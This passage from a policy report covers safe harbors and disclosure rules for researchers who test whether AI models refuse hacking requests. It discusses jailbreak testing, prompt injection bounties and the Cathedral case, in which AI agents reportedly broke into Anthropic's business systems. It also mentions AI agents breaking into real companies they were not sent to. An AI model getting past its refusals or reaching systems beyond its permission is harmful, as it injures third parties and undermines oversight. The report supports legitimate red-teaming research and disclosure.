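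CISA and its partners wrote the guide with conventional security flaws in mind, and some of its advice doesn't suit refusal testing. It suggests that companies ban copying data and repeatedly accessing a system, but a refusal test consists of sending a model many requests and saving the answers. The guide also recommends limiting exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw. That may take only one successful attempt for a software bug, but a single answer from a jailbroken model doesn't show whether the jailbreak is universal, which is usually what the developer most needs to know. A developer that wants refusal testing would have to rewrite these parts.

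The guide is not legally binding. *Policy Pulse* noted when the guide was published that it does not change the CFAA or any other statute. A company that adopts the sample clause is bound by its own promise. CISA requires US federal agencies to at least publish a policy for outside researchers, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of suppliers operating in the European Union.

### Latvia's draft and the outcome test

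Latvia has proposed protecting researchers by statute, with protection depending heavily on what happens to the system they test. Its Ministry of Defence opened a public consultation on the draft on July 29, 2026. The prime minister had asked for the proposal, according to *Vai pienācis “balto hakeru” laiks?* ("Has the time come for 'white hackers'?"), an article by the Latvian news outlet LA.LV. The ministry argued that researchers who work outside officially registered programs face legal risks and may therefore keep quiet about flaws they find.

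Latvia's draft rules would let anyone look for flaws in the systems of essential and important service providers and of critical infrastructure owners. BNN's *Latvijā grib legalizēt “ētisko hakeru” piekļuvi informācijas sistēmām* (2026) lists the conditions. Researchers may access only the data they need to find a flaw, and may do only what is necessary to identify, check and report it. Their actions must not put a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, its data or the organization's ability to keep operating.

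In *Policy Pulse*, disclose.io objected that the draft law's operative text never mentions the researcher's state of mind, so the law would protect "the research that turned out fine". That slightly overstates the problem, because the draft, according to BNN, permits access for the purpose of discovering a flaw. But this purpose test is weak, because a criminal looking for flaws to sell has the same purpose.

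But Disclose.io is right on its main point, that a researcher could act carefully and still lose protection because a fragile system crashed. The ministry's explanatory notes make this harsher by resolving any doubt in the organization's favor. Under the notes, researchers are also expected to hold back unless they are certain that an action is safe, and they can't be certain of that when they can't see inside the system.

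Outcome tests have some advantages. A court can establish whether a hospital's network went down much more easily than it can establish what somebody was thinking, and any attacker who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. The hospital also suffers the same damage whatever the attacker intended. Disclose.io's suggested fix would keep some of these advantages while adding an intent requirement and turning the conditions about harm into a rebuttable presumption. Harm would count against the researcher, who could answer by showing, for instance, that they had taken proper care. That seems clearly better than the draft, especially for AI. Anthropic believed its hacking exercises were cut off from the internet when its models broke into real companies, and a small university group could easily make the same mistake.

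The draft Latvian law would require the organizations it covers to pass researchers' reports to the national cybersecurity authority and fix the flaws. According to the explanatory notes, these organizations couldn't use their own program rules to narrow researchers' rights. But the draft leaves Latvia's criminal code unchanged. According to the notes, research that meets the draft's conditions wouldn't be a crime under that code, but prosecutors and courts don't have to accept this interpretation. Latvian researchers have reason to worry about prosecution, since *Policy Pulse* reports that police opened criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš in June 2026, after he publicly analyzed a breach at the state forestry company.

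### Lithuania's statute

Lithuania, Latvia's neighbor, put conditions for researchers into its Cyber Security Law in June 2021. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence had drafted the amendment to give people a legal basis for searching for flaws and disclosing them. HackerOne's *Cyber Security Law of the Republic of Lithuania No. XII-1428*, an entry in the company's collection of disclosure rules, summarizes the conditions:

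- The search may not disrupt or alter the system, its services or its data.
- The researcher must stop searching after identifying a flaw.
- The researcher must report the results within 24 hours of starting the search.

The ban on disruption depends on the outcome, while the other conditions concern conduct. The conduct conditions are precise, which helps researchers tell in advance whether they are complying. But they would suit refusal testing poorly. A tester who had to stop at the first refusal failure could never measure how often a model fails, and few serious studies of a model would be finished within a day.

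A statute like this can bind prosecutors, courts and system owners, which a charging policy can't, but it can also change. The consolidated text of Lithuania's law, the Seimas' *Lietuvos Respublikos kibernetinio saugumo įstatymas* (2014), took a wholly new form in October 2024, and parliament amended it again in June 2026. Anyone planning research there should check the current wording instead of relying on the 2021 conditions.

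A German draft law would not have treated access as data espionage if the person intended to find a flaw and report it responsibly, according to SC Media's *Legal protections for security researchers sought in new German draft law*. That test depends almost entirely on the person's purpose. The UK's planned defense would leave most researchers no better off, according to people briefed on it who spoke to The Record for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

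### Five cases

The tests lead to different results in some fairly ordinary situations. The table assumes that an AI developer has adopted the guide's sample promise for refusal testing, and Latvia's draft has become law and covers the developer's servers.

| Case | Purpose (US charging policy) | Conduct (the guide's sample promise) | Outcome (Latvia's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student finds a jailbreak and reports it at once | Passes | Passes if the student tried to follow the testing rules | Passes if the service kept running normally |
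| A consultant sells the finding | Depends on the buyer and on how the consultant asks for money | Depends on the policy's rules about sharing | Probably passes, unless the sale puts the system at risk |
| A tester publishes a working jailbreak | Doubtful if the developer hasn't fixed it | Fails if the tester ignored an agreed delay | Probably fails, because publication endangers the system |
| A tester's model damages a stranger's server | Passes if the tester designed the test to avoid this | Passes if the tester tried to follow the rules, but the promise doesn't bind the stranger | Fails |
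| A rival gathers answers to train its own model | Fails | Fails | Passes on harm, but fails the requirement to be looking for a flaw |

Failing one of these tests only removes a protection. A prosecutor or company would still have to prove its case.

Selling a jailbreak to the model's developer through a bounty program is probably acceptable under the US policy, because the developer will use it to improve the model, but selling it to a broker who supplies attackers clearly isn't. A consultant who reports a flaw uninvited and asks for payment falls between these two cases, and a Latvian case shows that doing so can end very badly.

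Raimonds Skuruls, an inventor, found a flaw in a system run by Latvia's road traffic agency, reported it to the agency, and asked for €1,000 for his part in checking the system. According to nra.lv's *Izgudrotāju Skurulu par CSDD IT sistēmas "cauruma" atklāšanu soda*, the agency and the police announced in November 2018 that they had uncovered an extortion attempt. An appeals court acquitted him in 2022, finding that he had discovered the flaw rather than created it and that fixing it was the agency's job. Prosecutors challenged the acquittal, and in February 2026 another court convicted him and fined him €4,290, treating the request for money as extortion. He has appealed.

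Latvia's draft might not have protected him, because it regulates access to systems and he got into trouble over the invoice. Olavs Cers, a lawyer quoted by LA.LV, criticized the draft for offering researchers no reward. It would help if lawmakers at least clarified whether researchers lose their protection by asking for one. Until a law settles this, the safe course is to report the flaw unconditionally and seek payment only where the owner has published an offer.

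A tester who publishes a working jailbreak before there is a fix may sincerely think that publication is the only way to get the developer to act. That might satisfy the purpose part of the US definition, but the release is hard to describe as designed to avoid harm. Publishing the results without the prompts would be much easier to defend. Even if the tester publishes the prompts, the Department of Justice requires proof of knowing unauthorized access, and misusing information that the person was entitled to obtain isn't enough. A tester who found the jailbreak on an ordinary account therefore probably still hasn't committed a crime under the CFAA.

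The outcome test is simplest, and least fair for criminal law, when an experiment damages someone else's server. It treats someone who built an isolated network and checked it twice the same as someone who gave a jailbroken agent open internet access and left it unattended. The US definition separates them because only the first designed the experiment to avoid harm. The server's owner may reasonably want compensation from both. Civil law can provide that without making the careful tester a criminal, and none of these protections stops the owner from suing.

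A rival company that wants training data might send thousands of prompts, some of them about hacking, and store every answer. In the developer's logs this could look much like a large refusal study, and it wouldn't damage the servers. The two differ in purpose, so a definition of good faith can't leave purpose out entirely. Purpose is hard to prove directly, but how someone uses the results is easier to observe. A refusal study leads to a report or a paper, while the rival's answers end up in a training set. The third part of the US definition, on how people use what they learn, is therefore perhaps the most practical.

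Testers can make their purpose easier to prove by writing a dated plan that states the research question, the permitted targets and what will happen to the models' answers. Such a plan would be useful evidence under any of these rules, and complete logs would show whether the testers followed it.

### What US AI laws contain

None of the ten state AI bills that disclose.io reviewed has a safe harbor for researchers who use frontier models. The bills come from seven states, and by August 2026 four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. The ten bills require large AI developers to do things like publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, but they don't make researchers liable for anything.

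The bills could still affect security work indirectly. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for risks including a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That wording does not distinguish an attacker from a tester hired by the system's owner. California's law and several similar ones are narrower, because they cover a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a person directing a model step by step, but it may not exclude an automated scanner that the system's owner has approved.

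These provisions apply only to disasters. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. Ordinary security tests come nowhere near these thresholds. Disclose.io worries that developers will comply by restricting any ability that could theoretically contribute to such a disaster, and so will refuse ambiguous requests more often. It presents this as an inference, and notes that developers were already refusing hacking requests before the bills existed. The laws probably add a little pressure to refuse, but there isn't yet evidence of how much.

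Connecticut's law handles good-faith research best. As *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* explains, it builds permission into the definition of a cyberattack. The term covers only access that was unauthorized or exceeded the permission given, and that corrupted data or a system or made it unavailable. If a company hires someone to attack its own server with a model's help and the server crashes, that isn't a cyberattack under the law. An ordinary refusal test isn't one either, because an exploit that a model writes but nobody runs doesn't break into or impair anything.

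This helps because a developer in Connecticut has no statutory reason to treat authorized testing as one of the catastrophes it must prevent. It isn't a safe harbor, though, because the developer can still refuse the request, suspend the account or sue over its terms of use. A safe harbor would have to forbid the developer from treating the authorized test as misuse.

Congress hasn't filled the gap. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbor for generative AI research as part of a broader bill on platform transparency. Recent bills have focused on other things. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would put new requirements on frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Cybersecurity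 Dive reports that the bill would also require AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws. That access could be very useful to those developers, but it would go only to a chosen group and wouldn't by itself protect an outsider who tests whether a model refuses hacking requests.

According to *Policy Pulse*, the defense bill the House passed in July directs regulators to update purchasing rules so that contractors can receive reports of security flaws in the federal systems they run. The Senate's version has no equivalent provision.

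The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check developers' work. The announcement doesn't mention protection for researchers who check models uninvited. But the sponsors were still drafting the bill and asking experts for advice, so researchers had a chance to ask for that protection.

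## What company safe harbors promise

No US statute specifically protects people who test AI models uninvited, so they depend mostly on what the developer promises. A developer can promise to treat the testing as authorized, waive its own terms and leave the tester's account open. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues described what a full promise would contain. Developers have since adopted parts of it, but mostly not the parts that someone testing refusals would need.

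### The 2024 proposal

The proposal had 23 authors, most of them academics, who drew on their own experience of testing AI models. Midjourney had banned one of them, Reid Southen. The group asked developers for two commitments, both covering research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids. Getting a model to write malware would count, even though it isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

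Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's disclosure policy. Under the suggested wording, the developer would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws. It would also give up any claim about bypassing digital locks and waive any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

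Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company shouldn't be the only one to decide who acted in good faith. This seems right, since a company that can decide afterward who deserved protection hasn't promised much.

The technical safe harbor is weaker, because the developer would promise only to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. A company probably can't honestly promise more while most suspensions are automated. The developer would also promise not to use possible harm to its interests as a reason to limit research, and to restore any account it had wrongly penalized.

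In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy covers, report what they find promptly, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would have to avoid disrupting the service or destroying data. If a flaw exposed someone else's information, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. A researcher who tests a chatbot by sending it requests from their own account can meet these conditions fairly easily.

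### Independent review of suspensions

Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to stop companies from deciding alone who keeps an account. In the first, universities and nonprofits would approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Longpre's group proposed piloting this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers. The second was an appeals process for people whose accounts a company had suspended.

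They also sketched a combination of the two. Before starting, a researcher would register their name, institution, account key, timeline and the forbidden topics they planned to raise. If the developer's systems later flagged the account, staff would look for the form. Without one, they could suspend the account. With one, they would check three things:

- whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution
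- whether the flagged requests matched the plan
- whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing early

Suppose a graduate student registers a plan to study whether a model refuses malware requests, and the company's monitors flag the account for asking about ransomware. Those questions fit the plan, so the account should stay open. A request for help breaking into a named bank's network wouldn't fit. If the company still had concerns about a registered researcher, it could suspend the account but would have to give the researcher's institution its reasons. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

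The proposal would work well for academics, but requiring affiliation with a recognized institution would exclude freelancers, who do a lot of security research. The legal safe harbor has no such requirement, so a freelancer could be protected from a lawsuit and still lose their account.

### What companies did next

Longpre and colleagues described the signatories of their open letter as researchers, practitioners and advocates in various disciplines. The signatories asked for voluntary commitments, so companies were free to ignore the letter.

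Before the letter came out, OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal in January 2024 and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The published proposal welcomed this but said it left some doubt about which activities qualified. Cohere, a smaller developer, already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported the harmful outputs, though it made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for conventional security research, and both reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

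In February 2025, several of the same authors looked again in the Stanford HAI policy brief and found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside testers. They were campaigning for a change and may have judged developers strictly, but their finding rests largely on published policies that anyone can check.

### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a standard promise to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, explained why in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. She said the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, and she thought that without it, industry should do the groundwork.

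A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith AI research to be authorized, which weakens any claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The promises cover research on AI systems that the company owns or controls, if the tester reports the research while the program is active. Someone who attacks a model for a month without finding a refusal failure may think there is nothing to report, but a strict reading of the reporting condition would then leave the whole month unprotected. A short report of the negative result would be a sensible precaution.

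The company makes three promises:

1. **It exempts the research from its own terms.** The exemption applies "on a limited basis" to any restriction that would interfere with the research. This removes most of the contract risk. It also removes the usual reason for closing a tester's account, but the company doesn't actually promise to keep the account open. Since Longpre and colleagues found terms that let developers close accounts without giving a reason, this is a legal safe harbor with at best an implied technical one.
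2. **It won't sue the tester or report them.** This holds even if the tester bypasses technological measures that protect the system, so the company gives up the Section 1201 claim as well. The promise not to report people, presumably to the police, goes beyond what the 2024 proposal asked for.
3. **It will speak up if somebody else takes legal action.** The company will make known that the research was in good faith, but only if the tester asks and the company has the information.

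HackerOne based its definition of good faith on the Justice Department's but made two useful changes. HackerOne's version lets research look for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw, and a refusal failure is plainly one. It also omits the restrictive word "solely."

The statement also lists conduct that may fall outside the definition, including withholding findings until somebody pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. The first and last examples cover cases that other rules handle badly, those of consultants who demand a fee and rivals who collect answers as training data.

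The statement leaves open who decides whether research was in good faith. In its guidance for customers, HackerOne recommends that the company and the tester try to agree, and look to common practice if they can't, rather than the company deciding alone. It also recommends that companies not withdraw protection retroactively. These are good rules, but they appear on a help page and not in the promise itself, so a tester might struggle to enforce them.

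It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. It did list Anthropic among its customers, but customers have to opt in to the framework, whereas new programs get HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor by default. Adopting the AI framework doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge while inviting tests of little besides its website.

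Anthropic doesn't seem to have adopted either safe harbor for its main bounty. In HackerOne's record of the bounty policy that Anthropic published on May 7, 2026, the fields for both are blank. The record for an older reporting program that Anthropic has closed shows the Gold Standard as adopted. Anthropic apparently moved researchers from a standard promise to one it wrote itself.

### What the developers' own programs cover

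Developers' own bounty and disclosure programs mostly cover other things. The Google row below comes from the 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues, and Google may have changed its terms since. In 2023 it committed to expanding its bounties to reward AI safety research.

| Program | Are refusal failures in scope? | Are hacking-related ones? | Does it protect accounts? | Does it require silence? |
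|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | No, with case-by-case exceptions | No, with the same exceptions | No promise in the announcement | No rule in the announcement |
| Anthropic public bug bounty (May 2026) | No, but Anthropic asks for reports by email | No | No, the promise covers only legal action | Yes, until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Only universal jailbreaks about biological threats | No | Free access for authorized tests, but no promise about suspension | Yes, under a non-disclosure agreement |
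| Anthropic program for Fable 5 (June 2026) | Only hacking-related ones | Yes | No promise in the announcements | No rule in the announcements |
| Google (as of 2024) | No safe harbor for them | No safe harbor for them | No appeals process | Outside the 2024 review |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Examples include text planted by an attacker that takes over someone's AI agent at least half the time, and a way to evade an account ban. The program pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

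OpenAI's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. Its examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats something a search engine would find, and it's reasonable not to pay for those. But the exclusion also covers jailbreaks that produce working exploits. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A jailbreak for hacking may not qualify, because the victims usually aren't OpenAI's users and the fix may be more training.

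OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak in its private biology program from $25,000 to $50,000, and Anthropic's biology program pays up to $35,000. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of the latest model and classifiers. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

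Anthropic lists jailbreaks as out of scope for its public bounty, but asks people who find one to email enough detail to reproduce it. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains a similar exclusion and request. But the company's usage policy has prohibited jailbreaking without prior authorization, and its safe harbor covers only research that follows the bounty policy. A tester who sends the email may therefore be giving Anthropic written evidence of a breach, with no clear promise of protection. Anthropic probably wouldn't punish anyone for a helpful report, but testers need a safe harbor mainly for when their relations with a company have gone bad.

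The program for Fable 5 is the best match for testing hacking refusals. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne when the model returned to service, and invited researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic didn't promise in either announcement that it wouldn't sue testers or that they would keep their accounts, so it's worth checking the program's own terms for those promises before starting. A tester could still reasonably argue that an invitation to submit jailbreaks is also permission to look for them.

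A company can protect research without paying bounties for it. To avoid thousands of trivial reports, OpenAI could keep jailbreaks out of its bounty program and still promise not to sue the people who look for them or suspend their accounts. It could make most of the legal promise at almost no cost by using HackerOne's text.

### The limits of a promise

Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits by the developer but not from prosecution. They recommend that governments deal with criminal liability, ideally by statute. This gap is fairly small for an ordinary refusal test, but much larger if the model reaches someone else's server. Under HackerOne's statement, the company can't authorize research on other people's AI systems, and its promise doesn't bind other people.

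Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic reserves the right to change its bounty policy at any time by publishing a new one. The old policy still covers flaws that researchers have already disclosed, but someone four months into a six-month study may not have disclosed anything yet, and so may lose its protection. Testers can reduce this risk by saving a dated copy of the policy and reporting findings as they go.

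The most serious limit is that the company may decide for itself whether a researcher complied. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues objected to nearly the same words in 2024. Anthropic adds that it will generally presume good faith if people follow the policy, so most researchers will never notice the clause, but it would matter to someone whose findings embarrassed the company.

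### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic accused Cathedral, a security startup, of breaking Anthropic's bounty rules. Cathedral had tested Anthropic's business systems rather than its models' refusals, but the dispute shows that a company judging research on itself can accuse the researchers of breaking its rules.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral, an AI startup, said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic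 in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reported access to employee details and internal messages.

Anthropic's published rules let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists, and forbid accessing stored communications unless the access is inadvertent. If Cathedral's agents reached salary records and internal messages, Anthropic is probably right that they went too far, since much less access would have proved the flaw existed. Accounts published throughout the summer describe agents breaking into places where nobody had sent them, so it would be a weak excuse for Cathedral to say that its agents chose where to go.

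Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. The further Cathedral's agents got, the better its publicity, but the weaker its claim to have followed the rules. Anthropic benefited from describing the intrusion as minor and improper. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) connects Cathedral to DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort that Musk once led. This connection proves very little, but some readers will suspect Cathedral's motives because Musk's own AI company competes with Anthropic. An independent reviewer could learn more from the agents' logs.

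Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for such a reviewer. A fair process might well have come out against Cathedral, but without one, outsiders have to choose which of two interested parties to believe. Even a ruling in Cathedral's favor wouldn't have bound the company that made the third-party software.

A refusal test rarely touches anyone's private data, so the tester has an easier time than Cathedral did. The rule about minimal exploitation could still cause a dispute, because a tester needs many forbidden answers to show that a jailbreak is universal. A developer that disliked the result could call every answer after the first excessive, and under Anthropic's wording the developer would have the final say.

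### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The main objection to safe harbors is that attackers would claim to be researchers, and developers can't easily tell the two apart.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later judgment of what people did. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not be protected. They borrow this argument from an earlier proposal to protect social media research, which held that such a safe harbor wouldn't enable any additional malicious use.

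This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor. A criminal who uses a model's exploit on a stranger's server has violated the conditions, so the developer can still sue. The developer's terms did little to deter that person in the first place, since someone willing to risk prison for extortion is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

The reply works less well for accounts, because an attack may be over by the time anyone reviews the conduct. Suspension also limits how many times someone can try, and many jailbreaks take a lot of attempts. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbor, and that someone may have to review an exemption in advance, or at least when a suspension looks unfair. They expect registration and university involvement to rule out the vast majority of malicious users. That's plausible, but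 nobody has tested it, and an attacker could still steal a registered researcher's account key.

An account that stays open keeps its safeguards, which limits the danger from impostors. The model would still refuse hacking requests and the classifiers would still block them, so an impostor would mostly gain extra attempts, all of them on record. Suspensions also hurt honest researchers more than criminals. A criminal can open another account with a stolen card, while a researcher who opens one after a ban may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

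Developers therefore have little excuse for withholding the legal promise from people who test refusals. They can reasonably keep the power to suspend accounts before reviewing a case, provided that a person then reviews it quickly and the researcher can appeal to someone outside the company. A thirty-day suspension would be too long for a student with a deadline, but it would be better than the permanent, unexplained bans that some researchers have had. Longpre and colleagues wrote that the trade-off deserved more empirical study. Developers' records of appeals could help if they show how many self-described researchers were lying.

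## Who is told about a refusal failure, and when it is published

Company safe harbors usually protect researchers only if they report what they find, and many also require them to wait before publishing. Both conditions come from software security, where the flawed software usually has one owner, who can usually fix it. A refusal failure may involve several developers, and perhaps none of them can fix it completely.

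### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Thirty years ago, some researchers published software flaws as soon as they found them, because they thought companies wouldn't fix anything without public pressure. Companies objected that this exposed customers to attack before a patch existed, and coordinated disclosure was the compromise between the two sides.

The guide that CISA and its partner agencies published in July 2026 sets out the usual steps. A researcher privately sends the company a summary of the flaw or a proof of concept. The company replies within two or three business days, works out how serious the flaw is, writes a fix and ideally lets the researcher check it. It also gives the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws. The two sides then agree on a date to publish an advisory, so that customers know what to install.

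When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator such as CISA can help. Its staff first check whether the flaw seems real and whether someone else has already reported it, then study it with the companies concerned, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

Researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 more for users to install the fix if the company meets the deadline. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires. In Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "disclosure"*, Bruce Schneier liked the added pressure on companies but worried that announcing a flaw without indicating its severity could cause needless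 panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The 90-day wait is arbitrary. CISA and its partners suggest that the two sides negotiate its length, and warn that a long wait doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw. They add that a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. AI has also made the wait harder to keep to. *Policy Pulse* reports that an Anthropic program found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that some volunteers who maintain such projects asked the company to slow down.

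### Where a jailbreak doesn't fit

The first difficulty is knowing whom to tell. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. Anthropic found that other models could match the results in Amazon's report, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber says Amazon found the same behavior in every leading model it tested, including its own. But whether an answer is a refusal failure depends on what the developer meant to block, so the same answer could be a failure for Anthropic's model and intended behavior for OpenAI's. A researcher often can't tell which it is without asking the developer.

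Refusal failures are also harder to confirm than software flaws. A software flaw normally either works on a given version or doesn't, whereas a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. The developer may also update the model without telling anyone, so that last week's jailbreak no longer works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting system, reports that developers say they need to know the model, the version, and whether the person used the website, the programming interface (API) or another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A useful report should also include how many attempts succeeded.

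The classifier that Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique also blocked harmless coding requests more often, whereas software patches rarely turn away honest customers. It did not stop jailbreaks in general, and doing so may be impossible. A fixed publication date therefore makes more sense than having researchers wait until the developer has fixed the whole problem, which may never happen.

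A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can protect every user at once, so users don't need an extra 30 days to install a fix. Anthropic had its new classifier ready in under three weeks, though under extraordinary pressure, so 90 days looks like plenty for a hosted model. That time helps much less with open-weight models, because copies that people have already downloaded won't change.

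Publication is the most awkward step. A software advisory helps customers because they have to install the patch. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, so a working jailbreak is of little use to them, but an attacker can paste it in. The public has good reason to know which model failed, how often, how much the answers would help an attacker and what the developer did. A researcher can publish all of that without the prompts. Leaving the prompts out mainly hurts other researchers, who can't repeat the test exactly.

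### What AI vendors say they will accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviews the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40 percent ran bug bounties, 16 percent accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, 48 percent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent had no channel.

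The policies that did mention AI were much readier to accept some reports than others.

| Type of report | Times mentioned | Times accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying the model itself | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
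| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Only three of the 264 companies said in their policies that they accepted jailbreak reports. The problem is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because a company may accept reports that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy didn't mention them. Eight companies, including OpenAI, took AI reports through a separate channel that paid nothing. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic opened its program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

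OpenAI excluded jailbreaks because, it said, they can't be fixed directly. That is a fair reason not to pay for each one, but it hardly justifies not hearing about them. Google's reason was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That may be true when the model writes offensive text, but a working exploit harms other people, who may never have used Google's model.

Piao and colleagues also point out that many products run on another company's model, so someone who gets a shopping assistant to write malware may not know whose model it uses. They recommend that the company selling the product either forward the report to the model's developer or say publicly whose model it uses.

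### One report for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and others, proposed a standard flaw report and a shared coordination center in March 2025. Longpre and colleagues followed it with FLARE-AI, a working, open-source reporting form that connects existing organizations instead of replacing them.

A comparison of 12 existing reporting systems found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. Only two included a question about whether the person had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said this was critical for deciding what to deal with first. There was little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting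 channels.

FLARE-AI's form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system won't accept because even possessing it can be a crime. The answers determine which questions follow. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would presumably count as a vulnerability, since an attacker could use it. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30. Researchers can also state whether, when and where they plan to publish.

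When the researcher names the affected models, the system suggests developers, coordinators and public databases to notify about the flaw. The researcher can send the report to any of them at once, or download it and send nothing. The design gives developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. Without this separation, a researcher who warned a dozen organizations about a jailbreak could easily leak a working prompt to all of them.

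FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of reports centrally, which is sensible because a store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target. According to Schneier on Security, F5, whose networking equipment many large corporations use, disclosed in October 2025 that government-backed hackers had stolen information about flaws it knew of but hadn't yet patched.

There is little evidence yet on how well the system works. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, and asked the security researchers among them to use prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. These testers complained about ambiguous terms and questions that didn't let them answer "unknown", and the team made changes. Some warned that slightly different versions of the same jailbreak could flood the people who receive reports. Even a good form can't make a developer act on a report, and the team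 leaves it to future work to measure whether this one leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### An invented report to three developers

Suppose a graduate student finds a way of wording requests that gets three models to write working exploits. Two of the models' developers, Alder and Birch, run their models on their own servers. The third, Cedar, publishes its model for anyone to download. All three developers say they want their models to refuse such requests. The student used ordinary accounts and tested the exploits only on a home machine with no internet connection.

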